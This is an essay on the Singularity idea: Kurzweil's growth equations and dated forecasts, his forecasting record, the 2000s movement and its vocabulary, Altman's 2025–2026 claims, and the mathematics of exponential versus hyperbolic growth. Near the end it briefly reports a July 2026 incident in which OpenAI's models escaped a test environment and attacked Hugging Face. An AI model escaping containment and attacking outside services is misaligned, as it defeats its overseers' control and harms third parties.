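Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and the speed at which knowledge grows, *dW/dt*, is proportional to computing power. Together they give *dW/dt* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, so knowledge grows at a constant percentage rate. The solution is

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start and *e* is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth, and computing power grows at the same rate.

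Kurzweil's chart curved upwards more steeply than that, because the doubling time had been getting shorter. He put this down to money. Spending on computing, *N*, was itself growing exponentially, and he assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to spending multiplied by what each dollar buys:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate is now *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃*e*^(*c*₄*t*), which rises exponentially, and the solution is a double exponential. With *A* as another constant and exp(*x*) meaning *e* to the power *x*, it is

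W = A exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t))

These equations contain no infinity, whatever date one puts in for *t*.

Kurzweil called the solution in the 2001 version a double exponential, but the formula he printed has *t*² in the exponent, so its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. He corrected this mistake in 2005. It did not affect his dates, because he took them from a separate formula he had fitted to the data.

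A more serious problem is that his equations do not quite match his explanation. He held that people spend more on computing because it has become better value, but his equations make spending rise over time regardless of what happens to computers. If spending rose in proportion to computing power instead, *dW/dt* would be proportional to *W*², and knowledge would grow hyperbolically and reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil included this equation in the appendix, along with the general rule that any power of *W* above 1 gives the same result.

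His other assumption, that computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, also keeps the curve finite. He called it conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. In 1999 Hans Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's power Vinge had used, modeled this multiplying effect in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. In his model, each unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed follows a regular Moore's law. If computers add it themselves, at a rate proportional to their speed, the speed becomes infinite at a definite time. It also does so if people keep adding knowledge at a steady pace and computers gradually overtake them, which Moravec thought the most realistic case.

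Kurzweil rejected hyperbolic curves because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the trends so far matched a double exponential. The physical objection is sound, but it does not show that growth was never hyperbolic.

He therefore needed another justification for the word "singularity". In 2001 he described it as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", when technology seems to people with unaided brains to be expanding at infinite speed. When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the idea, Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that he was comparing it to "the event horizon surrounding a black hole". An event horizon is hard to see past but densities there are finite, so, he wrote, "discussions of infinity are not relevant".

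### When does $1,000 buy a brain?

The formula Kurzweil fitted to his twentieth-century data gives *S*, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This comes to about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. Over that century, the doubling time falls from roughly four years to 1.2 years.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he was using 10¹⁶, the top of a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ that he had drawn from computer models of particular brain regions. He thought this was enough to do what the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹.

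Kurzweil's formula gives the computing power that $1,000 buys in a given year as a power of ten. For 2023, dividing the 123 years since 1900 by 100 gives 1.23. Raising 3.4 to that power gives about 4.5, multiplying by six gives 27, and subtracting 11 leaves an exponent of 16. The formula therefore predicts that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, which Kurzweil equates with the capacity of one human brain.

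The table repeats the calculation for his other figures. The last column gives the results without the second level of exponential growth, with the doubling time fixed at its value for 2000.

| What $1,000 buys, in calculations per second | Year from Kurzweil's formula | Year if doubling time stays at 1.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (lowest estimate for a brain) | 2017 | 2018 |
| 10¹⁶ (the 2005 estimate) | 2023 | 2026 |
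| 2 × 10¹⁶ (the 2001 estimate) | 2024 | 2028 |
| 10¹⁹ (every neuron in detail) | 2032 | 2038 |
| 10²⁶ (ten billion brains) | 2049 | 2066 |

Kurzweil was right that his estimate of the brain's computing power could be badly wrong without moving the date much. Raising it a hundred-thousandfold, from the lowest figure to the highest, delays the date by only fifteen years. Whether growth is exponential or double exponential also makes little difference to when $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain, but it changes the date for ten billion brains by seventeen years, and his argument for 2045 depends on when $1,000 buys that much.

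Kurzweil's statements of the date vary a little. In the 2001 essay he wrote both that personal computers would match the brain around 2020 and that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing around 2023. He also assumed that, from 2000 onwards, computers would do the kind of calculation that neural networks need, which he estimated was at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional calculation. By his estimate, this assumption moved the date about six years earlier. In 2023, a consumer graphics processor still fell short of 10¹⁶ conventional calculations per second for $1,000 by a factor of a hundred or more.

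### Software by 2029

Kurzweil expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human, and he bet that one would do so by 2029. He thought this would require software as well as hardware, and that the surest way to get the software was to copy the brain's methods.

He supported this with another set of trends. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of scan databases were doubling every year, and scientists were quickly turning new data into working models. They had already modeled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because it has to fit in the genome. In a talk from about 2001, reprinted in Kurzweil (2020), he put the genome at 800 million bytes, or only 23 million without the repetition. He said much of the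 brain's complexity comes later, from random wiring that experience then prunes.

Doubling scanner resolution does not double understanding of the brain, though, and this is the weakest part of the case for 2029. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, pointed out that he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so his argument does not show that the two would be ready together. The genome argument limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but even a short description can still take a very long time to work out.

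Brain research has fallen behind Kurzweil's schedule. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he called it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, but nobody has them in late 2026. In 2001 he had also described another route, in which engineers would train large neural networks to understand language, and the computers would then read "all of the world's literature" and gather knowledge on their own. He presented this as one possibility and called copying the brain the most compelling one, but the language route is much closer to how companies now build their leading AI systems. His forecast for 2029 may therefore prove more accurate than the reasons he gave for it.

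### From 2029 to 2045

In 2005 Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence about sixteen years before the Singularity. AI Impacts used his book to reconstruct the short calculation behind his date for the Singularity.

Kurzweil estimated that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and that the world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing. At that price, the computers built in one year would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. That is at least as much as all human brains combined, assuming ten billion people with 10¹⁶ each.

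Kurzweil did not regard this as the Singularity, because he thought it was not yet a profound enough expansion of intelligence. He expected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A trillion dollars would then buy 10³⁵, a billion times the power of all human brains combined, so he set the date at 2045.

The billion is only the number of times $1,000 goes into a trillion dollars. AI Impacts asked why a "profound and disruptive" change should come at this point and not in the early 2030s, and Kurzweil gave no reason beyond his judgement that the earlier expansion would be too small. The date depends heavily on the multiple chosen. With his formula and a trillion dollars a year, the annual output of computers reaches a thousand times all human brains in 2034, a million times in 2042 and a billion times in 2049. For 2045 the formula gives only about 24 million times,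 so the book's date is a few years earlier than the curve in its appendix supports.

AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil compared the machines built in a single year with all the brains in existence, when he should have counted all the machines still running. They considered the gap minor because computers last only a few years.

A more important problem is that Kurzweil's calculation estimates when there will be an enormous amount of computing, not when the Singularity will happen. He wrote that the Singularity comes when technical progress is too fast for people without enhanced brains to follow. That speed depends on what the machines can invent and how long it takes to test and build the results, and he offered no formula that converts an amount of hardware into a speed of invention. He chose 2045 by assuming that the hardware available by then would be enough.

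### What changed by 2024

In a talk from about 2001, Kurzweil recalled predicting in his 1980s book that machines would equal humans sometime between 2020 and 2050, and said he had basically not changed his mind. He placed the Singularity just before the middle of the century.

According to the publisher's summary of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil's sequel, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and the Singularity will still occur by 2045. The Singularity is described differently, however. In 2005 Kurzweil defined the year as the point when machine intelligence would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence, whereas the summary describes people who connect their brains directly to AI and become a million times more intelligent. Such connections were always part of his vision, and the two figures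 do not conflict, since one is for the world and the other for a single person. But a direct connection depends on surgery or some other way into the brain, and the price of computing is a poor guide to progress in that.

### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil has often cited his past predictions as a reason to trust his method. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and counted 127 of them, or 86 per cent, as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade predictions from the same book, and they were less generous. Their verdicts on the 2009 predictions were split roughly evenly between right and wrong, and they marked more than half of the 2019 predictions as plainly false.

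Part of the gap comes from how near misses are scored. Kurzweil's category "essentially correct" included predictions that came true a little late. Many predictions are also unclear about whether a technology only has to exist or ordinary people have to be using it.

His other forecasts from the period raise the same problems. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Most graders would count that forecast as correct. In 2001 he wrote that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century. Language programs were producing fluent prose by 2020, but whether they understood what they had read depends on how one defines understanding.

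At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years, drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that this would take five to ten years and that the drugs would work by blocking a gene that controls how fat cells store fat. Highly effective weight-loss drugs arrived around 2021, but they work mainly by reducing appetite, not by blocking that gene. They came several years later than Kurzweil predicted, though his estimate was arguably still closer than Watson's.

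Two other medical forecasts failed outright. In his talk from about 2001, he suggested that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. In 2005, he expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases during the 2010s.

Kurzweil's forecasts have been most accurate where he extended a measured trend in computing, and least accurate where he assumed that faster computers and more data would bring similarly fast progress in other fields. In medicine, for example, new treatments need trials in human patients, which take years however cheap computing becomes. His dates for human-level AI and the Singularity depend on both kinds of forecast being right.

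## Who used the word in the 2000s, and for what?

Vinge and Kurzweil meant different things by "the Singularity", and most of the people who spread the word in the 2000s did not choose between the two meanings. Many belonged to a small network of mailing lists, institutes and conferences, centred on California, that shared speakers and funders. In 2007 one member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, described how badly the members' theories conflicted.

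### The mailing list and the first book

Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy*, subtitled *Vaccine for Future Shock*, in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The science writer Adam Becker considers the institute's email list more influential than the magazine ("Machines of Loving Grace", in *More Everything Forever*, 2025). Nick Bostrom was active on the list as a graduate student. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose members wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing.

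The Extropians never agreed on what "the Singularity" meant. Their published FAQ defined it as the midpoint of an S-curve, when technology develops fastest. Hanson organised the 1998 symposium to keep people to Vinge's version, but complained during the discussion that many preferred to talk about their own.

Damien Broderick, who took part in that symposium, had published *The Spike* in 1997 and brought out a new edition in 2001. Broderick (2012) calls it the first book devoted to the subject. He pictured progress much as Kurzweil did, as a series of S-curves, each replacing the last as it flattened. But like Vinge, he thought the series would end in "opacity", with nobody able to form reasoned expectations.

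*Excerpts from The Spike* includes Vinge's reply to Roger Penrose, who held that neurons use quantum effects beyond the reach of ordinary computers. Vinge answered that if the effect was physical, engineers could learn to reproduce it, though that might take extra decades. He thought the important question was what the engineers, or the machine itself, would build five months later.

### Joy, Lanier and the Stanford panel

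The subject reached a much larger audience in 2000. On 1 April the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a panel at Stanford University on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, echoing the title of Kurzweil's latest book. Kurzweil and Moravec took part, along with the writer Kevin Kelly, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. The panel's question was about superhuman machines and did not depend on the shape of a growth curve or on any limit to prediction.

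Joy had just published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology might copy themselves out of control, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Kurzweil opposed that remedy, but when the two appeared together as optimist and pessimist, he usually ended up defending Joy's view of what was feasible. When a Nobel prizewinner on one panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that the work would take that long at the current pace. But he said the pace was doubling every decade, so it would take only 25 calendar years, which have now roughly passed without anyone building such a machine.

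Kurzweil told this story in a summary of his planned book on KurzweilAI.net, the website he launched in 2001. Molloy (2001) copied the whole text to the Extropians list in case it disappeared from the internet. Kurzweil also recalled that when he wrote his first book in the 1980s, he had found it hard to see beyond the "event horizon" of superhuman machines, but after twenty years of thinking about it, he believed he could. So his earlier view was much closer to Vinge's.

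The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the whole outlook in "One Half of a Manifesto", also in 2000. He rejected, among other beliefs, the idea that computers would reach a critical point around 2020, after which human life would be either impossible or unrecognisable. That idea combines superhuman machines with a prediction horizon. Lanier mainly argued that software stayed fragile and became more bloated as hardware improved. Vinge had made a similar point in his "Murphy's Counterpoint", but as a way his own prediction might turn out to be wrong.

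### Institutes and conferences

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two technology entrepreneurs. The institute first aimed to build a machine that could improve its own intelligence, so "Singularity" in its name referred to superhuman minds. Yudkowsky soon became more worried about the goals such a machine would have, and the institute turned towards making it safe.

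John Smart, a writer on the future, ran the Accelerating Change conferences at Stanford from 2003 to 2005. He expected technology to keep speeding up along a broadly predictable path. Kurzweil and Vinge both spoke at the 2005 conference, each using "Singularity" in his own sense.

The institute then organised the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in May 2006, with university partners and support from the investor Peter Thiel. The speakers included Kurzweil, Smart, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, More, Drexler and Hofstadter, as well as the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who opposed re-engineering human beings. Kurzweil and Smart represented the idea of a steep curve of accelerating change, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom represented the idea of superhuman intelligence. The audience could easily have mistaken these different ideas for several arguments for the same event.

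*IEEE Spectrum* brought in more sceptics for its June 2008 special issue. Besides Vinge and Hanson, the contributors included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected intelligent machines but thought the Singularity would be a period rather than an event. The science journalist John Horgan argued that neuroscientists understood far too little about the brain to copy it, and called the Singularity a religious vision.

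Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in 2008, was mainly a school for business and technology leaders. Google, Autodesk and other Silicon Valley firms helped fund it. It taught Kurzweil's version of the Singularity, with courses on technologies that seemed to be improving exponentially. In that setting "the Singularity" meant little more than rapid progress, and students could use the trends without believing that machines would ever surpass people. Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering in 2012, at the invitation of its co-founder Larry Page. Becker quotes Lanier as saying that for many of the most influential people in the industry these ideas were "guiding principles, not just amusements".

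### Yudkowsky's three schools

In September 2007 Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing separate theories into "Singularity paste". He divided the theories into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: Kurzweil, Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock* | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive. |
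| Event horizon: Vinge | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. | Only someone at least as clever can know what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion: Good and Yudkowsky | Minds cleverer than people can use their extra intelligence to make themselves cleverer still. | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits. |

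The core claims are compatible, but the strong ones conflict when someone extends a curve past the creation of superhuman minds, as Kurzweil did. He expected machines to match people in 2029 and reached 2045 by extending the trend in the price of computing for another sixteen years. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, he could know nothing about those sixteen years. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is right, research in those years would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and 2045 is probably far too late. Vinge had less of a problem because he used the hardware trend only to date the arrival of superhuman minds.

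The event horizon view conflicts with that of Yudkowsky's own school, though he did not spell this out. Anyone who says that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits is predicting something about what lies beyond the horizon.

Kurzweil could answer part of this argument. In his model, better computers had always helped engineers design their successors, so intelligent machines would continue the curve. Whether they would do that or bend it sharply upwards depends on how strong the feedback becomes, which logic alone cannot settle. The other contradiction depends on the word "absolutely". Yudkowsky illustrated the strong event-horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. You have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it will move, but a much weaker player can predict that it will win. A few broad predictions of that kind would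 be enough to reconcile a curve with a partial event horizon.

Vinge moved between the core and strong claims. In 1998 he retreated to saying that progress would become qualitatively less understandable. But in his February 2007 notes for *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he wrote that events beyond the Singularity were as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm".

Yudkowsky dismissed the Extropian definition, the midpoint of an S-curve, because it gives no reason why that moment matters. A fourth meaning, which he found among people who had heard about the Singularity at third hand, also annoyed him. To them, the Singularity was "geek religion", in which a group of nerds expected some enormous, unspecified event.

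### The rapture of the nerds

The comparison with religion predated most of the organisations. In the afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that evidence for a technological singularity was mixed up with religious excitement about the year 2000.

In 1998, David Brin compared hopes for the Singularity to a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", in which people expect science, instead of prayer or moral discipline, to lift humanity to a higher state. His examples ranged from Marxism, Freudianism and eugenics to the nuclear-power enthusiasts of the 1950s and the campaigners for space colonies in the 1970s and 1980s. He noticed that such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society, which can be unkind to bright, awkward people. None of these movements delivered what its believers expected, which is a reason for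 caution, but Brin chose only disappointments. A fair estimate of how often such hopes fail would also include ambitious predictions that came true, such as powered flight and the eradication of smallpox. Brin's own belief in a coming Singularity rested partly on his dread of the alternative, which is the kind of reasoning he was warning about.

The best-known jibe is "the rapture of the nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, God will take believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The phrase appears as "the Rapture for nerds" in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. Its heroine is a socialist at war with people who have turned themselves into machines. Shalizi (1999) reviewed the novel with delight in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, Hanson (2000) told his fellow Extropians that "people like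 us are clearly the bad guys".

MacLeod may not have invented the phrase, which the novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a comic novel in 2012. In an online discussion of the book, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Stross said that MacLeod had reported picking the phrase up elsewhere, but Stross could not remember the original source.

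The novelists who repeated the joke had mixed views of the Singularity. Stross complained in 2006 that no writer about the near future could ignore it. In an interview quoted by Canavan (2008), he said many of these writers were misusing Vinge's idea as "magic pixie dust" that could do anything. He called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" in the 2012 discussion, and said it would be rather cool if everyone went off to an AI heaven. He was firmer in *Dude you broke the future* (2018), where he gave up on the Singularity as a way of explaining the world and cited his atheism as one reason.

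When Doctorow interviewed Kurzweil for *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, he wrote that he could not tell whether belief in the Singularity was technical or spiritual. He introduced another definition, the moment when people can digitise human intelligence. After that, he wrote, progress would double every eighteen months, then every twelve, then every ten, and eventually every five seconds. In a column for the science-fiction magazine Locus (2007), he compared the Singularity, a story of progress towards a perfect future, with the Fall, a story of endless decline from a perfect past. He considered both illusions.

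The hope of escaping death is the most obvious link with religion. Kurzweil's father died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. According to Becker, Kurzweil said the loss first led him to think about what future technology could do. He has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and other papers, and he expects a future AI to use them to build a convincing replica of his father.

### Do forecasters expect to be saved in time?

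Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) made the charge of wishful thinking specific enough to test. It started from an observation by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk in Linz, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. Rodney Brooks later wrote that the years matched for every forecaster. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

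Kelly and a researcher then gathered all the predictions of the Singularity they could find. Kelly used these and similar remarks by the journalist Joel Garreau to formulate the "Maes-Garreau Law", that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

Kelly's count does not really support his law. Only half the forecasters expected the Singularity before they died, even though he assumed they would live to 100, so a forty-year-old could name any date in the next sixty years and support the law. Maes had made the more striking claim that the dates cluster near the end of the forecaster's life. Kelly also suggested that people tend to imagine the future within their lifetimes because they find it hard to picture the world after their own death, an explanation that does not depend on wanting to live for ever.

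Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether predicted dates for human-level AI cluster around the forecaster's expected death. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave dates for human-level AI. For 55 of those, they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death, compared with about 17 per cent if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after it.

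AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test on an edited version of the same data. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, older forecasters should have expected a much shorter wait than younger ones. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, which is practically zero.

Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions* acknowledges that the Singularity Institute paid for the database, so the institute had an interest in the result. But the researchers published their data, and another finding was less flattering. Of the 62 predictions they classified as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classified as non-expert. This range is convenient because it is close enough to make the work sound urgent but far enough away that few people will have to answer for a mistake during their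 careers. The fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet, which invalidated their comparison of experts with non-experts. The error did not affect the test of lifespans. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions, 36 per cent were still for 10 to 25 years ahead.

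Both tests concerned human-level AI, which would not in itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts accepts that the law might still hold for mind uploading or the Singularity, which could save lives. Kurzweil's case suggests that a good test would also have to choose its dates carefully. He will be 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity, which puts it beyond a normal lifespan. But in 2024 he told an audience that by 2029, when he will be 81, medicine would give diligent people back a year of life for every year that passed. His hope of living to see the Singularity depends on that earlier date.

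Yudkowsky gave the most direct reply to the religious charge in Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Horgan asked him why it was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky answered, and he advised anyone worried about goblins in the closet to open the door and look. Some people would be escapist whether or not machines could improve themselves, so their escapism is poor evidence either way.

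The sociologist James Hughes, a former executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, accepts that transhumanism resembles religious millennialism. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, he traces the movement's hopes back to religious millennialism and magical medicine, and argues that the Enlightenment turned them towards science. Religious origins need not count against an idea, since modern medicine has them too.

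Yudkowsky is right that motives cannot show whether a prediction is true, but they do matter when a forecaster asks to be trusted without giving evidence. Whether Kurzweil's price trends hold depends on the measurements, whatever he feels about death. But no measurements support his judgement that a billion times all human brainpower would be enough for a Singularity, so the suspicion of wishful thinking is harder to dismiss there.

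### Why researchers changed their vocabulary

By the early 2010s, many of the people most concerned with superhuman AI were giving up the word. The Singularity Institute sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, and soon afterwards became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky told Horgan that "Singularity" had become a "suitcase word", with meanings that could not all be true, and that he had stopped using it.

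He had other reasons to separate himself from Kurzweil. He thought AI was a software problem, and that nobody could use Moore's law to predict when it would be solved. He did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from merging people with machines. He also believed that the changes between 1930 and 1970 had been bigger than those between 1970 and 2010. So he rejected much of the case for accelerating change but still thought an intelligence explosion was possible.

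Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* because he thought people used it in too many senses and it had picked up utopian, almost millenarian associations. The terms that replaced it, "superintelligence", "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff", are narrower, so researchers can disagree about one without disagreeing about the others. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they would last, from minutes to centuries. In these terms, someone can clearly state that they expect superintelligence after a fifty-year takeoff, even though it is hard to say whether that counts as believing in the Singularity.

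The word remained in academic use. The philosopher David Chalmers put it in the title of a long 2010 paper, in which he argued that people should take the idea seriously, but the argument he examined was I. J. Good's.

### "The Gentle Singularity"

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the word back to wide attention with his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and added that things were so far much less weird than one might have expected. Nearly 600,000 people read the essay, according to *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), a scathing Ars Technica article about him.

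Altman mixed all three of Yudkowsky's schools. He used Vinge's metaphor of an "event horizon", but evidently did not mean a limit to prediction, because he also forecast what AI would do in 2026, 2027 and the 2030s. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is an idea from the intelligence explosion school. Altman also described progress as a single smooth curve that looks vertical when you face forwards and flat when you look back. This is almost exactly Kurzweil's view, and if it is correct, the Singularity does not happen at any particular moment.

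The title was also meant to reassure. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes it as part of the essay's effort to persuade, since it suggests a large but manageable change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that things would go badly by default and that Altman was trying to convince people otherwise.

A year later Altman was less guarded. In a podcast interview in July 2026, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk wrote much the same on X, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. These included an incident that month in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

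Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He thought a Singularity would require AI that set its own goals, could sustain itself and escaped human control. The models had crossed a boundary, but they were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. His test is stricter than Altman's and differs from Vinge's and Kurzweil's, since neither of them included independent goals in the definition.

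Altman's claim is hard to check because he gave no measurement that would show it to be false. It is premature by Kurzweil's published standard, since nobody claims that machines have a billion times the intelligence of all human beings. The senses of the word have also blurred, as the *Fortune* article shows. Quiroz-Gutierrez credited Kurzweil with the idea of a Singularity after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict, although Kurzweil had argued since 2001 that people could say meaningful things about what would come after it.

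## Can an exponential curve contain a singularity?

An exponential curve cannot contain a singularity, because its value is finite at every date, however large it becomes, and every stretch of it has the same shape. Many people on both sides of the debate wrote as if it could. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an online copy of his 1993 paper, Vinge warned of "an exponential runaway", and Kurzweil placed the Singularity in the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked the whole idea in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), but he too described it as exponential growth taken to its "logical conclusion".

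### Why the curve has no knee

Suppose a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its own size, with *k* as the growth rate and *x*₀ as the size at the start:

dx/dt = kx

x = x₀e^(kt)

The doubling time is ln 2/*k*, or about 0.693/*k*, whatever the size of *x*. At 1 per cent a year, each doubling takes 69 years.

On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve seems to run flat for a long time and then turn upwards at a bend, often called the knee. The position of the knee depends on where the graph ends. If a quantity doubles every ten years and is plotted over a century, with the vertical axis just tall enough to fit, the curve reaches an eighth of its final height at year 70, a quarter at year 80 and half at year 90, so it appears to turn around year 70 or 80. If the graph is extended to 200 years and rescaled to fit, the turn moves to around year 170 or 180, and the whole first century lies within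 the bottom thousandth of the axis. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

Kurzweil used the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. Halfway across the board the inventor has about four billion grains, the crop of one large field, and the emperor gets into difficulty only after that. Kurzweil put computing at about the same place in 2001, after slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War. But the halfway point exists only because a chessboard has 64 squares. The thirty-third doubling is just like the thirty-second, and the emperor gets into difficulty because his rice stores are limited.

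Kurzweil's example of the internet has the same explanation. In the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time, and everyone noticed. The network doubled every year throughout, so it quadrupled in each two-year period and grew about a thousandfold in the decade between them. The public noticed the later growth because the network had become large compared with the number of people.

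A threshold of this kind can matter enormously, but its date comes from comparing the curve with something outside it, such as a store of rice or the speed of human thought. In a passage that Finney and colleagues discussed in 1998, Vinge was careful to claim only that faster simulations would give progress the "appearance" of being vertical.

### How growth reaches infinity

A small change to the equation produces a real singularity. Let the speed of growth depend on a slightly higher power of *x*, with *a* as any number above zero:

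dx/dt = kx^(1+a)

The percentage growth rate is now *kx*^*a*, which rises as *x* rises. To find how long the growth takes, divide both sides by *x*^(1+*a*) and add up the time from the start:

(x₀^(−a) − x^(−a))/a = kt

As *x* gets larger, *x*^(−*a*) shrinks towards zero, so the left side can never exceed *x*₀^(−*a*)/*a*. The whole climb from *x*₀ to infinity therefore fits into a limited time, *T*:

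T = 1/(akx₀^a)

Since *kx*₀^*a* is the growth rate at the start, the time until the singularity is 1 divided by the product of that rate and *a*. If growth starts at 1 per cent a year, the singularity is 100 years away when *a* = 1, 1,000 years away when *a* = 0.1, and 10,000 years away when *a* = 0.01.

When *a* is exactly zero, the same calculation gives ln *x* = ln *x*₀ + *kt*. The logarithm of *x* rises at a constant rate and has no upper limit, so *x* never becomes infinite in a finite time. When *a* is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth is the boundary between growth that slows down in percentage terms and growth that reaches infinity, although if *a* is very close to zero, the difference would not matter for thousands of years.

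The table compares three curves that start at 1 and initially grow at 1 per cent a year. The exponential keeps growing at that rate. In the double exponential, the growth rate increases by 1 per cent a year, and in the hyperbola (*a* = 1), it rises in proportion to the quantity.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
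| 75 | 2.12 | 3.06 | 4 |
| 87.5 | 2.40 | 4.05 | 8 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |

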